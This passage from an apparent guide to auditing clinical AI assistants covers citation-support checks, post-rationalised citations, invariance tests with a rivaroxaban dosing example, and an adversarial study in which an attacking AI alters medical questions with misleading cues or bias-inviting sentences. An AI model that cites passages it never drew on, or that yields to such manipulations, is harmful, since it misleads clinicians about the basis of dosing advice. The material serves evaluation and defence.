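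The first half of that conclusion is plausible but unproven. Each company's software ran only that company's models, so a habit that OpenAI trains into all its models would look the same as an effect of Codex. The opencode results are better evidence, because six models from five developers stayed within about 3 points of each other. When the researchers held one model fixed and changed the software, they compared accuracy, process scores and cost, but not claim support. The only judge of claim support was GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's systems ranked first.

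Failed claims were three to five times as likely to be unverifiable as contradicted. The systems seldom misread a laboratory value. More often they went beyond what they had retrieved, as when the assistant wrote "no history of bleeding" based on a letter that didn't mention bleeding. An auditor who looks only for contradictions would miss most unsupported claims.

Policy citations were much weaker. Nearly all led to a real passage, but the passage supported the claim only 46.7% to 81.4% of the time, depending on the system. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the judges sometimes refused credit for near-verbatim citations. Over the 750 cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 303 policy citations that led nowhere, while GPT-5.5 produced none.

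### Right judgements without a supporting passage

*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of model explanations that came without citations, so the audit had to include a search for the evidence. The team, from the US National Institutes of Health, gave three models the reports of 97 clinical trials and asked them to judge each trial's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or conduct distorted the result. The models answered a fixed set of questions and explained each answer. Human reviewers had already made the same judgements for a Cochrane review.

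For each answer, a program used the question, the model's answer and its explanation to search the trial report, and returned the five best-matching passages. GPT-5 then labelled the answer supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope, and quoted the passage it based the label on.

Liang and colleagues summarise the models' accuracy as 90% to 98% after reducing the answers to two categories, although it was closer to 80% in two of the five areas of bias. Only 60% to 65% of the answers had support. For the overall risk of bias, GPT-5's two-category answers matched the human reviewers' every time, but only about 63% of those conclusions passed the check for support.

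The remaining third were "not found", meaning that the evidence was missing from five short passages. The model had worked from the text of the whole report, so the evidence may be elsewhere in the report, and these results should not be read as inventions. Support rose steadily as the researchers increased the number of passages from one to three to five, and they did not test more than five. An auditor who uses this method should search the full document before counting a "not found" against the system.

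Comparisons made with the same check are easier to trust. When Liang and colleagues set GPT-5 to reason as little as possible, support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and accuracy from 89.5% to 77.7%, while the search performed about as well as before. A hospital could use the method this way to check whether a new model or setting has lowered support. The process took between 50 and 158 seconds per trial report.

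SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit, examined the web sources that models cite when answering medical questions. According to *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge found that half or more of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that working links did not guarantee full support, even for models with retrieval.

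### Answers that look well sourced

Harada (2026), in *Detecting Citation Veneer*, uses the term "citation veneer" for an answer that appears well sourced but is wrong, incomplete or unsupported. The proposed audit grid gives each answer a tag of six letters, with a capital where a feature is present and a small letter where it is absent:

- **C** means that the answer is correct.
- **E** means that the cited evidence supports it.
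- **N** means that the required numbers are present and match the evidence.
- **H** means that the answer hedges.
- **O** means that it has ornamental or promotional styling.
- **V** marks veneer, which is E without C.

A reviewer can scan a column of tags for cEnhoV, the pattern of a plain, confident and apparently supported error. An answer fails on N if it leaves out a required dose, threshold or date, and a partly correct answer fails on C if it lacks a necessary qualification. For example, "Take 15 mg of rivaroxaban daily" would fail if the question required the clearance threshold.

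Harada tested the grid on 120 questions about invented guideline passages, with scripted answers in several styles. In the fast-answer style, 93.3% of answers had supporting evidence, 73.3% were correct and 25.8% had the veneer tag. In the style that checked evidence first, 3.3% had the tag. Because the answers were scripted, these rates don't measure how often a real model produces veneer. Harada also assigned every label alone, and a check on public health claims had only 12 cases.

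The grid is useful because it keeps several judgements about one answer together. Separate averages for correctness and citation quality can both look acceptable even when the wrong answers are among the best cited. Sorting the tags by source can also reveal a cluster. For example, six of the nine fast answers based on one passage about medication after discharge had the veneer tag.

However, E requires the source to support the answer "as stated", and the correct answers in the main test came from those same sources. On a literal reading, few wrong answers would earn an E, apart from those that omit something. A hospital that adopts the grid should decide whether E records actual support or only the appearance of it, because reviewers who interpret E differently will produce different veneer rates.

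### Requiring a verbatim quote

A system can make its citations easier to check by quoting the text it relies on. A program can then confirm that the quote appears in the source, and the doctor can read it without opening another document.

*Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested how requiring an exact quote changes a model's behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 the abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both or neither. The models could also answer that the abstract was unclear. In one condition the models gave only the label, and in the other they also had to give an exact quote. The researchers ran each condition three times.

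When the models had to provide a quote, the share of usable answers fell from 98.3% to 92.8% for Gemini and by about 2 points each for GPT-5.2 and Claude. Accuracy dropped from 78.5% to 72.5% for Claude and did not change significantly for GPT-5.2 or Gemini, so requiring a quote doesn't necessarily make answers better.

Between 83.3% and 91.2% of runs included a quote that matched the abstract exactly. But when LLM judges were given only the label and the quote, they accepted the quote as support in 48.0% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the model and the judge. Keeping only the accepted answers improved the models' scores. A hospital could use the same filter to decide which answers a person should review, but the reviewer would also receive many correct answers.

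Zhang and colleagues checked claims at every stage where a quote can fail. They asked 14 models 222 questions written from four heart and diabetes guidelines, gave every model the same retrieved sections, and required a verbatim quote for each clinical claim. The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that passed each stage. The last column shows the percentage fully supported after the researchers searched the same sections for better quotes.

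| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quote | Quote supports at least part | Quote supports all of it | With better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

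Many of Claude Haiku 4.5's claims failed at the early stages because it left out citations or altered the wording of its quotes. Claude Opus 5 copied accurately but quoted too little. For example, a reply about rivaroxaban might give the dose, the clearance threshold and the instruction to take it with the evening meal, but quote only the dose. The last column suggests that the guideline did support most of these claims. The remedy is a longer or second quote, and the medical content may not need to change.

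A support rate also depends on how much text the judge reads. In CliniCARE-Bench, where the judge saw the patient evidence behind each citation, 88.4% of Opus 5's claims were supported. Here, where the judge saw only the quotes, 37.1% were supported. The tasks differ too, so the amount of text doesn't explain the whole gap. A vendor's report that "90% of claims are supported" is of little use to a hospital unless the vendor also says whether the judge read a sentence, a page or a whole chart.

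### Errors with the right passage in the prompt

A model can also draw the wrong conclusion from a passage that contains the answer. Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CARE-RAG* using the guidelines for written exposure therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients write about the trauma. They prepared 33 questions and asked each one with the right passages, with a mix of right and distracting passages, and with plausible but wrong passages.

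Most of the models answered every multiple-choice question correctly, but none scored above 90% on the yes/no questions. Two clinical reviewers reported that no model got every reasoning question right. For example, many models approved of giving feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. The therapist does not normally comment on the content, but may remark on how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting was legible. A model could cite the correct page of the manual and still fail to distinguish between these kinds of feedback.

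The study has only ten yes/no questions, and its main results combine the three kinds of passage, so they do not show how many errors the right passage prevented. The reviewers regarded the feedback question as a grey area. Even so, the example shows why the fifth level of the check has to cover exceptions and conditions. An auditor who found the words "feedback" and "first session" in the cited passage might otherwise pass the claim.

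### What citation checks miss

A citation check covers only the claims in an answer, so it cannot detect omitted evidence. If the assistant deleted its last two claims about the man with atrial fibrillation, the share of supported claims would rise from 60% to 100%, but the doctor would no longer see that bleeding and changes in kidney function were relevant. An auditor therefore has to consider claim support alongside retrieval coverage and a list of the findings the answer should contain.

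The source can also be incomplete. Two annotators initially disagreed on nine trials in the data that Windisch and colleagues used. In seven of these, the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease, but the full article showed that patients with localised disease could also enrol. A model that answered "metastatic" could have quoted the abstract exactly and passed the check with a wrong answer.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's purpose, which depends partly on its study design. A case report on one patient might fully support the sentence "15 mg was effective", but it would be a poor reason to choose a dose. The number of citations can also mislead. In the fracture study by Kutluay and Kondil, the same review article appeared under eight of the 15 topics and made up eight of the 11 fully accurate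 references.

A model may answer from what it learned in training and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation and gives the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looks for a document to match. The document supports the claim, so the citation is correct, but it is not faithful because the model didn't get the claim from the document. The log shows that the passage was in the prompt, but not whether the model used it.

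Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that a small change to the retrieved text can make a model cite a different source for the same answer. They copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, then ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

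In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) instead replaced a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. An answer with the false value came from the passages, and one with the original value came from memory. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory, and the four larger models cited sources for 89% to 100% of those claims. Both studies used small open models and general questions, so the rates for clinical systems are unknown.

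Automatic support checkers did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which the model picks a passage that agrees with its claim. In their experiment, though, the altered passages no longer contained the model's value, so a careful reader could have spotted the mismatch, and the failure was partly due to the checkers. In ordinary use the passage does agree with the claim, so comparing the two cannot reveal where the claim came from.

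Answering from memory matters little for today's patient if the claim is true and the cited source supports it. It becomes dangerous when the source changes, because the model may keep giving the old threshold while citing the new label. A hospital can test for this with an invented patient whose clearance is 44 and a copy of the label in which the clearance threshold is 40 instead of 50. A system that follows the altered passage will recommend 20 mg, and one that answers from memory will recommend 15 mg. A system might also report both the altered value and the one it remembers, and object that the source looks wrong. This would be the most useful reply in a clinic, and the largest model gave it in about a quarter of the cases that Abbas and colleagues recorded.

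## What happens when the question is repeated or reworded

Two doctors who ask about the same patient's rivaroxaban dose will rarely use the same words. If the model answers 15 mg to one and 20 mg to the other from the same chart, at least one answer is wrong, and an auditor can see this without knowing the right dose. In an invariance test, the auditor therefore repeats a question, or changes it in a way that should not matter, and checks that the answer stays the same.

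### Ways of asking again

The examples below use the 75-year-old man who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL. His clearance is 36 mL/min, so the label's dose is 15 mg.

| Test | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Ask the identical question again, with the same chart | 15 mg |
| Paraphrase | "What is the rivaroxaban dose?" becomes "How much rivaroxaban should he take?" | 15 mg |
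| Framing | "Is 15 mg right for him?" becomes "Is 15 mg wrong for him?" | 15 mg, although "yes" becomes "no" |
| Reordered facts | Give the creatinine before the age and weight | 15 mg |
| Irrelevant detail | Add that he is a retired teacher | 15 mg |
| Later panel | Ask the same set of questions months later | 15 mg, unless the guidance has changed |
| Must-change control | Raise his weight to 95 kg | 20 mg |

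The exact repeat should come first because it measures repeatability, which is agreement between answers to the same question asked under the same conditions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so identical questions can get different answers, as staff may notice when a hospital tool regenerates a patient's summary. Suppose the dose changes in 5% of exact repeats and 6% of paraphrases. The new wording has then added about one percentage point, but a tester who skipped the exact repeats would attribute all six points to it.

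How much a model's answers vary depends on how the question is changed. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four families of models on general-knowledge and opinion questions. The most common answer made up 91% of replies on average when a question was paraphrased, but only 41% when the order of the multiple-choice options was shuffled. Doctors do not give their assistant a list of options, so a hospital that tests with examination questions should keep the options in a fixed order. Otherwise it may measure a weakness that never affects its patients.

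### Some answers have to change

A system that recommended 15 mg to everyone would pass the first six tests for this patient. It would fail a must-change control, which alters a decisive clinical fact and checks that the answer changes as it should. If the patient's weight is changed to 95 kg, the Cockcroft–Gault formula gives a clearance of 57 mL/min, so the dose should become 20 mg.

This control is more useful when paired with a smaller change that should not affect the dose. If the man's creatinine were 1.4 instead of 1.5, his clearance would be 39 and the dose would still be 15 mg. A system that passes both tests is probably applying the threshold, whereas one that changes the dose in both may be reacting to any new number. If the tester deletes the weight from the chart, the system should report that it cannot calculate the clearance.

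A sensible scoring rule gives credit for a pair of questions only if both answers are right. Under this rule, the system that always outputs 15 mg scores zero on pairs with different correct doses, and one that picks between the two doses at random scores about 25%. The altered drug label described in the previous section is a similar control, but the tester changes the source instead of the patient's details.

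### Measuring agreement in six patients

Suppose a tester asks about each of six patients in four wordings: the original, a plain-language version, a version with the facts reordered, and a leading question ("20 mg is fine, isn't it?"). The table gives the system's answers in milligrams.

| Patient | Correct dose | Original | Plain language | Reordered | Leading | Majority-answer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
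| A | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
| D | 15 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| E | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
| F | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |

The majority-answer ratio is the number of times the most common answer appears, divided by the number of answers. It averages 0.83 here. Four other measures use the same answers:

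- **Average accuracy** is the share of all answers that are correct: 16 of 24, or 67%.
- **Verdict agreement** is the share of patients who get the same answer every time, right or wrong: 3 of 6, or 50%.
- **pass^k** is the share of patients for whom all *k* answers are correct. With *k* = 4, it is 2 of 6, or 33%.
- **pass@k** is the share for whom at least one answer is correct: 5 of 6, or 83%.

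The system's accuracy was 67%, but it handled only one patient in three correctly under every wording of the doctor's question. Pass^k cannot rise as the number of attempts increases, so a fair comparison of two systems requires the same number of attempts for each.

Accuracy also affects pass^k directly, since a model that often gets the original question wrong is unlikely to answer every version correctly. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026), a study of mathematical questions, therefore counted only the theorems that a model judged correctly in their original wording, and measured the share of those that the model got wrong in at least one rewording. On 43 theorems that all the models had judged correctly, the share was 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the rivaroxaban example, the model gets the original wording right for five patients and gives three of them a wrong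 dose in at least one rewording, so the share is 60%.

To check whether the wording really affected accuracy, the tester needs a method for paired answers, because all four wordings concern the same patients. Cochran's Q is the usual one:

*Q* = (*k* − 1)(*k*Σ*G*² − *N*²) / (*kN* − Σ*L*²)

Here *k* is the number of wordings, *G* is the number of correct answers for each wording (5, 5, 4 and 2), *L* is the number for each patient (4, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 0), and *N* is the total, 16. This gives

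*Q* = 3 × (4 × 70 − 256) / (64 − 54) = 7.2

The usual approximation gives about a 7% chance of a value this high if wording made no difference, but six patients are too few for it to be reliable. If the same pattern appeared in twelve patients, *Q* would be 14.4 and the probability about 0.2%. With only two wordings, Cochran's Q becomes McNemar's test, which compares the number of patients whose answer changed from right to wrong with the number whose answer changed from wrong to right.

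The system gave Patient F the wrong dose four times, yet this patient has no effect on *Q*, has a perfect majority-answer ratio and raises verdict agreement. Similarly, Thomas and Thomas note that their own measure of variation is zero for a model that is consistently wrong.

Testers also need a rule for replies that contain no usable answer. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) found that Meditron-7B, a medical model not trained to follow instructions, gave no valid answer in 99% of its replies to one set of questions. It scored 0.01 for consistency, but it would have looked almost perfectly consistent if "no valid answer" had counted as an answer.

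### Consistently wrong

Cases like Patient F's are common in practice. Hariprasad asked five small models 200 questions from each of three medical question sets. Each question was worded in five styles: original, formal, simplified, direct, and role-play, in which the prompt told the model to answer as a physician. Hariprasad set the models' temperature to zero to remove random variation.

Gemma 2, the smallest model, was the most consistent on MedQA, with an average majority-answer ratio of 0.89, but only 40% of its majority answers were correct. It gave the same answer in all five styles to 127 of the 200 questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong. A doctor who rephrased a question and took agreement as confirmation would have been misled more often than not.

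Llama 3.2 gave the same answer in all five styles to only 35% of the questions, but it was right more often than Gemma 2, with 49% correct. That difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The difference was much larger on questions about research abstracts, where Llama 3.2 got 65% right and Gemma 2 got 33%, though Gemma 2 was still slightly more consistent.

These models have two to seven billion parameters and run on an ordinary computer, so their error rates are weak evidence about today's leading systems. The repeated runs in CliniCARE-Bench are more informative about those systems. Chatrath and colleagues gave five systems three separate attempts at each of 148 cases, a subset with an unusually large share of indeterminate verdicts. The table shows the results in per cent.

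| System | Average accuracy | Correct all three times | Correct at least once | Same verdict all three times | Same wrong verdict all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7 | 64.2 | 82.4 | 79.7 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 60.8 | 82.4 | 76.4 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 80.4 | 77.0 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3 | 59.5 | 79.7 | 78.4 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6 | 48.0 | 72.3 | 68.9 | 20.9 |

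The share of cases a system got right all three times (pass^3) was 8.3 to 12.6 points below its average accuracy, depending on the system. Claude Opus 4.8 was right all three times in 64% of cases. If its errors had fallen at random across the cases, that share would have been only 38%. Its errors therefore cluster in particular cases, which it tends to get wrong repeatedly.

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy hardly changed across three attempts (a standard deviation of 0.7 points), but its verdict changed at least once in 21.6% of the cases. A hospital that repeated a benchmark and compared only the total scores would have missed these changes.

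In Chatrath and colleagues' results, between 48% and 64% of each system's wrong verdicts came from cases in which it gave the same wrong verdict three times. The rest came from cases in which the verdict varied, and asking again could have exposed those. Their conclusion that the systems are mostly "stably wrong", so that repeating a query will not reveal the error, is therefore stronger than their figures support.

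Verdicts were also more likely to be correct when they agreed. When all three matched, they were right in 70% to 82% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 36% to 50% for an average attempt when they did not all match. A hospital could reasonably send cases with conflicting verdicts to a person first, as long as nobody treats matching verdicts as proof of correctness.

Each system's lowest pass^3, the share of cases it got right in all three runs, was on one of the two indeterminate verdicts, where the system should hold back from a definite answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was right all three times in only two of the 14 medically ambiguous cases, though so few cases give only a rough estimate.

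### Opposite framings of the same evidence

The way patients ask about a treatment often reveals the answer they expect. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested whether this changes a model's conclusions when the evidence stays the same. They used the abstracts of clinical trials from Cochrane reviews as the retrieved documents. They wrote 6,614 pairs of questions, one framed positively and the other negatively, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Both questions in a pair came with the same abstracts.

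Eight models answered, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An LLM judge classified each answer by whether it described the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment. For comparison, the researchers also asked each model the positive question twice.

In the main comparison, the two answers to the identical question agreed 76.2% of the time, and the answers to opposite framings agreed 72.0% of the time. The framing effect is statistically clear but amounts to 4.2 percentage points. Almost 24% of the identical-question pairs disagreed, so without the exact repeats, a reader might have attributed the whole 28% disagreement between opposite framings to framing. Some of the disagreement between identical questions may come from the judge, and much of it may be mild, since an answer labelled "higher" and one labelled "uncertain" count as a mismatch.

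The effect was larger in conversations. Yun and colleagues wrote four-turn exchanges in which the patient first asks either how effective or how ineffective a treatment is, then mentions a friend's experience and online testimonials, and finally announces a decision to take or avoid it. Agreement was 78.4% for repeats and 70.7% for opposite framings. The gap was 7.7 points, compared with 3.0 for single questions. For most models, it tended to widen as the conversation went on.

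These conversations differ in fact as well as framing, because the friend got better in only one of them. A good assistant might respond to the two patients in different tones, but it should report the same direction of evidence to both, since the friend's story doesn't change what the trials found.

Asking in plain rather than technical language made no significant difference. In a smaller comparison, answers to oppositely framed questions agreed 71.9% of the time in plain language and 71.5% in technical language. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because the documents were the same for both wordings. In a live system, a patient who writes "womb cancer" may retrieve different trials than a doctor who writes "uterine carcinosarcoma".

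### Comparing the traces

When two answers differ, the traces can help show where the runs diverged. The simplest comparison is the overlap in retrieved sources (the Jaccard index), which is the number of sources that both runs retrieved divided by the number that either run retrieved. If Monday's run fetched the drug label, the creatinine and the weight, and Tuesday's fetched the label, the creatinine and the eGFR, the runs share two of four sources, an overlap of 50%.

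Overlap counts every source equally. Two runs could share nine sources out of ten and differ only in the source for the patient's weight, which the dose depends on. They could also share very few sources and both be adequate, if each found the dosing rule in a different copy of the label. An auditor should therefore also compare retrieval coverage, and then the tool arguments, because runs with the same sources can still produce different doses if one passes last year's creatinine to the calculator.

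An overlap score can't prove that the different sources caused the different answers. To test that, the tester has to freeze the retrieved passages by saving them from one run and giving the model the same text every time. Any remaining disagreement arises when the model writes the answer. Suppose the tester asks 100 questions twice, and 18 pairs of answers differ with live search but 7 differ with frozen passages. Generation then accounts for roughly 7 of the disagreements, and retrieval adds about 11.

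The subtraction is approximate, because a model's answers may vary more with some passages than with others. The tester can check the cause in a single case by swapping the passages. If the model repeatedly gives Monday's dose when it receives Tuesday's question with Monday's passages, the search probably caused the difference.

Freezing tool results is harder with an agent. The tester can play back the recorded result when the agent repeats an earlier call, but a new call has no recorded result. One option is to stop the run there and report the new call as a change in the search path.

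Yun and colleagues in effect kept the passages fixed throughout, so the disagreements between answers come from generation (and the judge), not from retrieval. They also compared which trials the paired answers cited. For every model, the average overlap for opposite framings was within 0.04 of the overlap for exact repeats. Framing therefore changed some answers' conclusions but barely changed which trials they cited, so comparing reference lists would have missed most of the effect.

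### Rewordings checked for meaning

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent attempt to isolate the effect of wording. GPT-4o-mini reworded 200 multiple-choice questions, half from MedQA and half from a set on diagnosis, in ten ways each, including expanding abbreviations, turning clinical terms into everyday ones, reordering the sentence and reframing the question. After several checks of meaning, 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings remained.

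Sixteen open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the options. This removed randomness from word sampling, so every change of answer came from the wording.

Rewording a question changed the answer 7% to 17% of the time on average, depending on the model and the question set. But for 15% to 37% of questions, the model answered at least one wording correctly and another incorrectly. A hospital would want the first figure to estimate how often a doctor's phrasing matters, and the second to see how many clinical questions are vulnerable to it.

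Reframing the question was consistently among the most disruptive changes. Switching from clinical to everyday language also caused many disruptions, particularly on MedQA, while expanding an abbreviation usually had little effect. Medical training did not reliably help, as some medical models were steadier than their general-purpose counterparts and others were less steady.

Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters had the steadiest result on the worst-case measure, 15% on MedQA, but it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. The measure counts changes between right and wrong answers, so a model that is wrong in every wording does very well on it.

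Confidence was a poor guide to whether answers were stable when questions were reworded. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had an average confidence of 90% on MedQA, but it got only 40% of the questions right, and for 36% of the questions, the wording affected whether its answer was correct.

Alkaeed and colleagues ran the models in a compressed form that needs less memory. They repeated the tests on eight models at full precision, and most of the results changed little. But for LLaMA 3.1, the share of diagnosis questions whose result depended on the wording rose from 12% at full precision to 20% when compressed. A hospital that runs a compressed model on its own computers should test that version rather than rely on results for the original.

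### Who decides that two wordings are equivalent

An invariance test is reliable only if the rewording preserves the question's meaning. If the rewording drops a "not", for example, the model should give a different answer, and the tester would record that correct response as a failure.

Text-similarity scores are a poor check on whether a rewording keeps the original meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can receive a high similarity score. They instead used three models trained to classify whether one statement follows from another. A rewording passed if at least two of the three models classified the rewording and the original as each following from the other. This removed 224 of the 2,000 rewordings. Two LLM judges and a clinician then reviewed the remaining 1,776. The LLM judges rejected 23, and the clinician reinstated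 eight of those.

The order of these checks makes good use of the clinician's time, but the review process has two weaknesses. Only one clinician took part, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed. The clinician also didn't review the 224 rewordings the software removed. If some of them were legitimate but unusually phrased, the final set may be easier than real users' questions.

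Yun and colleagues simplified "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" to "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" The reviewers of the simplified terms included a health communication expert and a physician. A patient might well write the plain version, but it leaves out the type of treatment and the type of tumour. When the abstracts are fixed, the model can recover both from them. In a live system, an oncologist could fairly say that these are different questions with different answers.

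Thomas and Thomas suggest a low-effort way to find faulty rewordings. A rewording is suspect if most models in a group answer the original question correctly but get the reworded version wrong. They audited 15 rewordings from their own data and found that 7 of them had changed the meaning. They also found four faulty rewordings among 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, a published benchmark, and removing those four dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

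This alarm could mislead in medicine, because models may share a real weakness, such as difficulty with everyday names for diseases. A flagged rewording should therefore go back to a clinician rather than be deleted automatically. Ideally, clinicians would write down the expected answer to each version before seeing any model's answer. For the rivaroxaban question, they would probably reject "his kidney function is 44" as a paraphrase of "his creatinine clearance is 44 mL/min", since a reader could take the number for an eGFR.

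### When an attacker chooses the changes

In the tests described so far, the tester writes the changes in advance. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) had another AI system search for changes that would make a model fail. They report that 94% of previously correct answers to MedQA questions became wrong.

For each of 16 models, the researchers took 100 questions that the model had answered correctly. The attacking system could alter a question with six tools: inverting the question, negating an answer, adding more wrong options, inserting a distracting story, adding a misleading cue or introducing a physiologically impossible finding. It had up to five rounds and chose each move based on the model's earlier replies. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions.

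The 94% is the share of questions for which the attacker found at least one change that worked, not the share of changed questions that got a wrong answer. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once for 94% of questions. The most damaging tool, inverting the question, overturned 60% of the answers on average.

Several of these changes also alter the question. "Which of these is not the treatment?" has a different answer from "Which of these is the treatment?", so a model that answers the first incorrectly has failed a must-change control. Before using any of the six tools, the researchers also told the models that more than one option could be correct. That instruction alone lowered median accuracy from 86% to 80%.

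The figure therefore can't be compared with the 7% to 17% that Alkaeed and colleagues report for rewordings that keep the meaning. An adversarial test is harsher by design. It is useful for finding failures that nobody thought to test for, but it gives a poor estimate of how often doctors will encounter them.

The attacks also worked on more realistic tasks. Pan and colleagues took 192 open-ended questions from HealthBench and attacked six of the strongest models. In 76% of cases on average, the attacker made a model violate a physician-written criterion that it had previously met.

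A separate set of 415 clinical scenarios is closer to the test of irrelevant details. Changes to the patient's social identity, style of language and emotional tone each altered the recommendation in about 24% of cases. Adding one sentence that invited a common bias, such as an appeal to authority, altered it in 81%. For rivaroxaban, such a sentence might be "The head of cardiology gives everyone 20 mg." Here too the attacking system picked the variant it rated most likely to work, so these rates are probably higher than random variants would produce. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more resistant, but a hospital could easily add a few such sentences to its own tests.

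### The same panel months later

Drift is a change in a deployed system's behaviour over time, caused by a new model version, new documents or new kinds of use. To detect it, a hospital can keep a fixed panel of questions, record the answers as a baseline, and ask the same questions again later.

*A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) proposes a panel modelled on the control samples that laboratories use to check their instruments. In each of 190 trials, ChatGPT 5.4 had to imagine two items as solid blocks and choose the harder one. The items were ten real materials, from marshmallow to steel, and five concepts that come up in sensitive conversations: life, kindness, silence, justice and death. A statistical model turned the choices into a hardness scale, with marshmallow fixed at 0 and steel at 100. Life scored 6 and death scored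 87.

Forcing a choice between two items lets a program compare the answers easily, and the materials serve as reference points. If a later run ranked marshmallow as harder than steel, something would clearly have changed. In Harada's single session, all 64 repeated pairs gave the same winner. A locally run model gave the same winner for 58 of the 64 and ranked polycarbonate as harder than steel, which is the sort of result that should prompt a review.

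Harada ran only one session, so it did not measure drift. The hardness of "death" has no established connection with safe medical advice. A shift could reveal that the vendor had replaced the model, which is useful when the product's interface doesn't show the exact version. It would not show whether the new model still doses rivaroxaban correctly. Harada presents the panel as an early warning and recommends also testing with clinical scenarios.

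In the study, changing the style or language of the surrounding text altered none of the choices, but a broader change to how the prompt framed the task reversed 3 of 36 pairs. A hospital that edits its own prompt between two runs could therefore mistake the effect of that edit for a change by the vendor. Harada advises keeping the prompt, the order of the questions and the raw answers from each run.

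For a clinical assistant, a panel of dosing and record questions about invented patients would be more informative, because the charts never change and clinicians can agree on the answers in advance. The hospital should run the panel several times at the start to learn how much the answers normally vary. It can then repeat the panel on a schedule set in the monitoring plan and compare the answers to each question with that question's baseline, using McNemar's test for two runs or Cochran's Q for more.

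Running the panel both with live search and with frozen passages also helps show why answers changed. If they change in both runs, the cause is probably the model, its settings or the hospital's instructions. If they change only with live search, the documents or the search engine have probably changed. That may be an improvement, since a revised label should lead to revised answers. A clinician has to update the expected answers whenever the guidance changes.

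### Following up a failed test

Suppose the assistant recommends 15 mg when a doctor asks a question in clinical language and 20 mg when the question is in plain language. The tester should first repeat both versions several times. If each version produces both doses, the system's answers aren't repeatable, and the wording may have little effect on the dose. If the dose consistently changes with the wording, a clinician should confirm that the two versions ask for the same thing.

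The tester then compares the traces to find the first step where they differ, which might be the search query, the retrieved creatinine or the calculator's arguments, and checks the suspected cause by holding the retrieved passages fixed. In this example, the search for the plain-language question might have returned a patient leaflet that mentions only the 20 mg dose.

The pattern of failures across a panel can also suggest a cause. According to Kamal and colleagues, answers that change with spelling or layout point to weak instruction-following, and answers that change with the order or labels of the options point to a bias toward certain positions or symbols. They regard failures on paraphrases and logically equivalent wordings as the most serious for interpreting opinion surveys. The same seems true of clinical questions, because users often reword them.

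How urgently a hospital has to act depends on what changed between replies. No action is needed if the advice about the evening meal moves from the first sentence to the last, but a change in dose from 15 mg to 20 mg might justify switching off dosing advice until someone has found the cause. The fix could be a better search query, or a program that calculates the clearance however the question is worded.

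After the repair, the tester should rerun the whole panel, including the must-change controls. A developer could make the answers to the two wordings agree by instructing the model to recommend 15 mg whenever it is unsure. The failed pair would then pass, but a patient who needs 20 mg might get too little.

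## Who grades an audit and how many cases it needs

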